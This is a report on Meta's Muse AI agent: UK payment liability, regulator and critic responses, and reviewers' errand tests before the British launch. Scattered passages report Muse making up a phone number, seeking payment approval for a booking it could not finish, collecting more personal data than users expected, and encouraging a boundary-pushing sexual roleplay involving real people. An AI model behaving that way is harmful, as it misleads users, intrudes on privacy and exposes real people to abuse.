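The shop finally answers the email and offers an exchange. Muse orders a replacement coat in the wrong size. Who has to put this right depends on how it happened:

- If Muse ordered the right size and the shop sent the wrong one, the shop is responsible.
- If Muse chose the wrong size and the customer approved it without noticing, she can usually still send it back, but may have to pay the return postage.
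- If Muse ordered the coat without her approval, she may be able to claim a refund for an unauthorised payment. British payment law predates agents like Muse, and it is unclear how it would treat someone who had given an agent the means to pay.

The FCA, which regulates financial services, is partly responsible for the last case. On launch day it warned technology companies to assess whether their agents provide regulated services such as payments or financial advice. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reported the FCA's view that a company can't escape financial rules by calling itself a technology provider. The warning applied to the whole industry, and the FCA didn't say Muse needed authorisation.

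Meta addresses mistaken purchases with an approval step, which Faisal reported is also in the UK version. The step does little to prevent an order in the wrong size, and Meta could even use the customer's approval to argue that the mistake was hers. The contract matters most when she can't cancel a purchase, such as a flight. The CMA says that terms should not surprise customers about who is responsible, but until Meta or the regulator explains the changes, it is hard to tell how much they would help her.

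### British critics of the government

Some of the most pointed British criticism was directed at the government. Tom Loosemore, who helped to set up the Government Digital Service, supported the regulators' letter but noted that it was mainly about consumers. As far as he knew, nobody senior in government had published a position on agents that use public services on people's behalf. He thought waiting would let Big Tech companies set the rules in their own interest.

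Mistakes in public services can be much harder to fix than shopping mistakes. A customer can return a coat, but a wrong answer on a benefit claim could cost someone months of income. Meta could reply that users can check a form before Muse submits it, but that is less reassuring for people who use Muse because they find the form difficult.

British rights campaigners also wanted more from the government. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), addressed to the Prime Minister, called for an AI bill with mandatory duties for companies and an independent regulator with the power to enforce them. Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch, signed it. The campaigners wrote it a week before the UK launch and didn't mention Muse, so their criticism is of the regulatory system that Muse entered. A voluntary monitoring scheme is less than they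 asked for. Meta's points about user control don't meet their demands either, because they want duties that apply whatever settings a user chooses.

No published UK survey appears to measure trust in Muse. The letter's signatories say that polling consistently shows public support for AI regulation, but people who want stricter rules may still trust Muse enough to use it. The regulators' online form won't measure public opinion either, since people who have had a bad experience are more likely to fill it in. A good survey would ask separately about reading email and spending money, because many people might trust Muse with only one of them.

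## What reviewers found before the UK launch

Reviewers in North America had Muse for eleven weeks before it launched in Britain. Most of those who used it to search, plan or sort email were pleased, but those who asked it to order things in its first two days had much more trouble.

### Seven errands, no orders

PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, published *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* a day or so after the US launch on 8 September. Muse completed none of the three errands the site gave it: reordering six rolls of toilet paper from Amazon, ordering a pizza from Domino's, and booking a restaurant table through the reservation service Resy.

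PYMNTS tested Muse by having it reorder toilet paper from Amazon, and blamed the problems on the preparation and the checkout, not the AI's reasoning. The tester had to share an Amazon login through a secure link before Muse could see past orders. Gmail and Calendar each needed separate authorisation. Muse then tried to pay through Link, but the checkout didn't go through. Reordering directly on Amazon took the tester less than 30 seconds.

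The 30-second comparison is a little unfair to Muse, because the tester already had an Amazon account and Muse was starting from scratch. A second order should be faster, since the login should only need to be shared once, but the initial setup doesn't explain the failed checkout.

On the same day, 9 September, the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives published *First Impression of Muse*, a more detailed trial. It covers four attempts to book or buy something and usually identifies the step that caused trouble. PYMNTS is less precise. Its toilet paper order apparently failed at checkout, since PYMNTS contrasts it with a direct order that had "no failed checkout". PYMNTS doesn't name the step that stopped the other two.

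| Errand | Tester | How far Muse got |
|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper from Amazon | PYMNTS | Past sign-in, then apparently failed at checkout |
| Pizza from Domino's | PYMNTS | Not completed, step unknown |
| Restaurant table through Resy | PYMNTS | Not completed, step unknown |
| Airbnb for eight adults | MBI Deep Dives | Reached payment, which the tester refused; Muse still lacked an Airbnb login |
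| Winter jacket from Patagonia | MBI Deep Dives | Found that the discount it had quoted was over |
| Deodorant from Amazon | MBI Deep Dives | Reached payment, then the tester cancelled |
| Chipotle meal through DoorDash | MBI Deep Dives | Stuck at sign-in |

The DoorDash order failed because Muse could not sign in with the tester's Google account. Each time Muse tried, Google asked the tester to confirm the login, the tester did so, and the process started again. The tester gave up after three rounds. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Google may have treated it as an unfamiliar device. The same problem could affect many other shops.

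During the Airbnb booking, Muse asked the tester to approve a payment and only afterwards explained that it couldn't finish the booking without an account. It asked for approval at the right point, but for a purchase it couldn't make.

The deodorant order came closest to succeeding, but the tester stopped it because of the delivery date. Muse had chosen an option that would arrive on 15 September, while Amazon's app showed the same product arriving within two days. The tester noticed this only by opening the app and repeating the search that Muse was supposed to save them from doing.

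Muse corrected the jacket's price before buying it. It told the tester that it had used "a catalog search and wider web sweep" to find the jackets. The newsletter guesses that the catalogue consisted of product lists that shops upload to Meta for advertising, often only once a day. If so, Muse may also have left out a better jacket because its listed price was out of date.

### Inboxes, eBay and a day trip

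Muse did better at tasks that didn't involve making payments. MBI's tester connected four Gmail accounts so that Muse could search them together, for instance to find an old flight ticket that would show when the tester moved house. The tester also set up a daily email check at 5am and a 6pm reminder about anything still unanswered.

Stephen Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, reached a similar verdict for the technology site Android Authority on 6 October. Radochia gave Muse three regular jobs:

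- Collect news on chosen topics every couple of hours.
- Search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics, such as old Palm organisers and Apple PowerBooks.
- Go through a crowded Gmail inbox for companies offering products to review.

The first eBay list included items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia told Muse to include only items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, put the newest listings first and leave out auctions without a fixed price. After that it "worked perfectly" and replaced about half an hour of searching each evening. In the inbox, Muse found an important message that Radochia had missed.

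The user can correct a bad first list on eBay after a minute's reading, but a bad first order costs money. Radochia was still unsure about letting an AI buy things, so Radochia's favourable week doesn't contradict the failed errands at PYMNTS.

Lance Ulanoff's TechRadar article of 28 September, *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, was more enthusiastic still. Ulanoff named the agent Charlie and used it for work and holiday planning. As in Radochia's trial, Muse found an important email that its user had overlooked. It then drafted a reply, edited it with Ulanoff and sent it. Ulanoff predicts that personal agents will probably "change the world", though finding one email is weak evidence for that.

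Mikah Sargent, a presenter at the podcast network TWiT, gave Muse the most varied set of tasks. TWiT's *What Is an AI Agent?* (15 October 2026) describes a request for a Saturday trip for two, within two hours' drive and under $200, with every stop open that day. Muse checked the weather, chose the Columbia River Gorge over rainier routes and produced an itinerary costing about $130. It also found three ramen restaurants open late on a Friday and built a working web page for counting glasses of water.

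Sargent's ramen request didn't mention gluten, but Muse included a gluten-free option because it had stored Sargent's need for one. This shows what a user gets in return for personal data. Sargent still preferred to handle purchases and messages to other people without Muse. Sargent also advised checking restaurant details, because in one early review Muse had given a phone number that it later said it had made up.

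Reviewers disagreed about how hard Muse is to set up. Karissa Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve" after a few days of testing for Engadget. M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, praised how easy it is to connect accounts. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect with a tap, and Google's services each need an authorisation. PYMNTS had counted those authorisations as an obstacle. They seem more worthwhile for someone who plans to use Muse for months than for someone making a single purchase, such as toilet paper.

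### "Works and creeps me out"

The Verge's reviewer tried Muse on everyday chores. AInauten, an AI news aggregator, summarised the review under the headline *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*. According to the summary, shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked, but Muse gathered far more personal information on its own than the reviewer expected. The summary doesn't list the individual tasks or explain "mostly", so it is weak evidence that Muse could complete a purchase.

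The discomfort is easier to interpret than the shopping result. A user who connects an email account may expect Muse to look up a particular message, but then find that it has also identified their friends.

The Week's *Muse* (2026), published in the magazine's US edition on 5 October, is a roundup of other publications' reviews. Two of the reviewers reacted very differently to the same access.

Eli Tan of The New York Times called Muse "the most useful AI app I have ever used". Tan had given it dozens of jobs, including ordering groceries and choosing fantasy football line-ups. Muse also phoned Tan's dental insurer, supplied a member number, answered a security question and waited on hold before passing the call to Tan. MBI's tester had suspected that agents would be most useful for jobs that no existing app does well, and waiting on hold is probably one of them.

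To get this much help, Tan had given Muse access to bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs, Ticketmaster and the restaurant booking service OpenTable, among others. Tan acknowledged that this might be too much for some people. Muse didn't buy anything without checking first, and MBI's tester saw the same.

Reece Rogers, writing in Wired, was more suspicious, wondering whether Muse was "more obsessed with collecting data about me" than with helping. Rogers came to feel that each exchange was a pretext for handing more information to Meta. The Week's subheading calls Muse "genuinely impressive". Those words are from Rogers, but they describe only how well Muse browses the web, so the subheading alone gives the wrong idea of the review.

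### What changed before November

Several updates and other changes separate the early American tests from the British launch:

- On 18 September Meta offered a Mac app through a waitlist. Usman Qureshi (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse on macOS to Take on Apple Intelligence*, reported that the list was for US users only and that Canadians needed a workaround.
- Meta opened Muse to Canadians on the same day, according to Austin Blake (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*.
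- On 20 September Todd Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had shut Muse out over security, privacy and transparency. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely.
- On 29 September Meta launched a small-business version in Canada. It connects to Shopify and the accounting software QuickBooks, as John Quintet (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada*, reported.
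- On 7 October version 10.0 added a proper iPad app, according to Blake (2026), in *You Can Now Download Meta’s Muse AI for iPad in Canada*.
- On 12 October Meta announced two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Blake (2026), in *Meta Says Muse Is About to Get a Lot Smarter and Safer*, reported that Meta had built them to handle more complicated tasks and to remember what users said in earlier conversations.

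The new models are the change most likely to have improved Muse's performance. A more capable model might have looked for the faster deodorant delivery or avoided inventing a phone number. It probably wouldn't have helped with the DoorDash login, because the problem was between Google's security check and Muse's browser. Sargent's trial came out three days after the announcement, so it may have used either the old model or a new one.

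Payment may also have improved. At the US launch, The Next Web reported that Meta had promised support for Shop Pay and the password manager 1Password. Shop Pay was working by the UK launch. 1Password could make signing in less tedious, but it is unclear whether Meta has added support for it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the failed errands after these changes. Visa's shopping test suggests that agents generally still had difficulty buying things in early November. The toilet paper and deodorant tests took place before Amazon's block, so anyone who repeated them afterwards would have run into the block, regardless of any update.

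### Set against the British accounts

Reviewers in both the UK and the US complained most clearly about personal data. Jonathan Bell, in Wallpaper*, objected to how much of it Muse asks to see, as Rogers and The Verge's reviewer had. No update between September and November appears to have addressed the complaint. The better memory that Meta promised in October could make Muse more helpful but also add to this concern.

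Reviewers also described Muse creating extra work, but in different ways. PYMNTS compared Muse to an intern who needs supervision at every step, so the extra work came from setting up a task the user wanted done. Jonathan Bell complained of tasks that nobody needed. Ulanoff saw Muse's constant search for ways to help as its defining feature. The same tendency can produce an unprompted reminder about a missed email or an unprompted chore, and a reviewer's opinion of it may depend on which came first.

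An American report raised a more serious version of the complaint that Muse is too deferential. In *No One Is Like This*, published by 404 Media on 12 November, Samantha Cole (2026) reported that a user called Vanniall had tested whether Muse would stop a fan scenario that pushed at boundaries. Muse instead encouraged it and exchanged sexual messages while playing real people. This was one user testing Muse's limits rather than using it for errands, but it happened only weeks before the British launch, so excessive agreeableness was not limited to the first few days.

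These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. If the consensus Jonathan Bell described came largely from American reviews, the British article repeats the earlier findings without confirming them.

Opinions of the mascot differ more. Radochia thought the friendly presentation would help people who find AI daunting, and enjoyed watching an orange cat called Lotus type at a laptop. Siegler, who named the avatar Moneypenny, found talking to a character natural. The British critics who disliked the mascot write about design, which may explain the disagreement better than their nationality does.

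The early British accounts concentrate on Muse's manner and its access to data, so no fault can yet be attributed to British shops. Some differences in what users can do are already visible, though. The Mac app that Sargent mentioned in October isn't among the versions Faisal listed for the UK. DoorDash doesn't deliver in Britain under its own name. Domino's and Resy operate there, but neither is among the twelve launch partners whose names are public. Sainsbury's is one of the twelve, and because it works directly with Meta, an out-of-date price like the one on the Patagonia jacket should be less likely there.

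Some testers also used Muse much more than others. MBI's tester, who was trying to find its limits, used 81% of the free weekly allowance in about a day. Radochia, who was also on the free version but had settled into a routine, used about 6% a day. Muse also had much more information about Tan, who connected bank accounts, than about Radochia, who mentions connecting only Gmail.

A British reviewer could make a much closer comparison by repeating one of the errands that failed in America. Ordering from Domino's is the obvious choice, since it sells pizza in both countries and Amazon's block doesn't affect it. The reviewer would need to record which accounts Muse could use, which version was running and, if the order failed, at which step.
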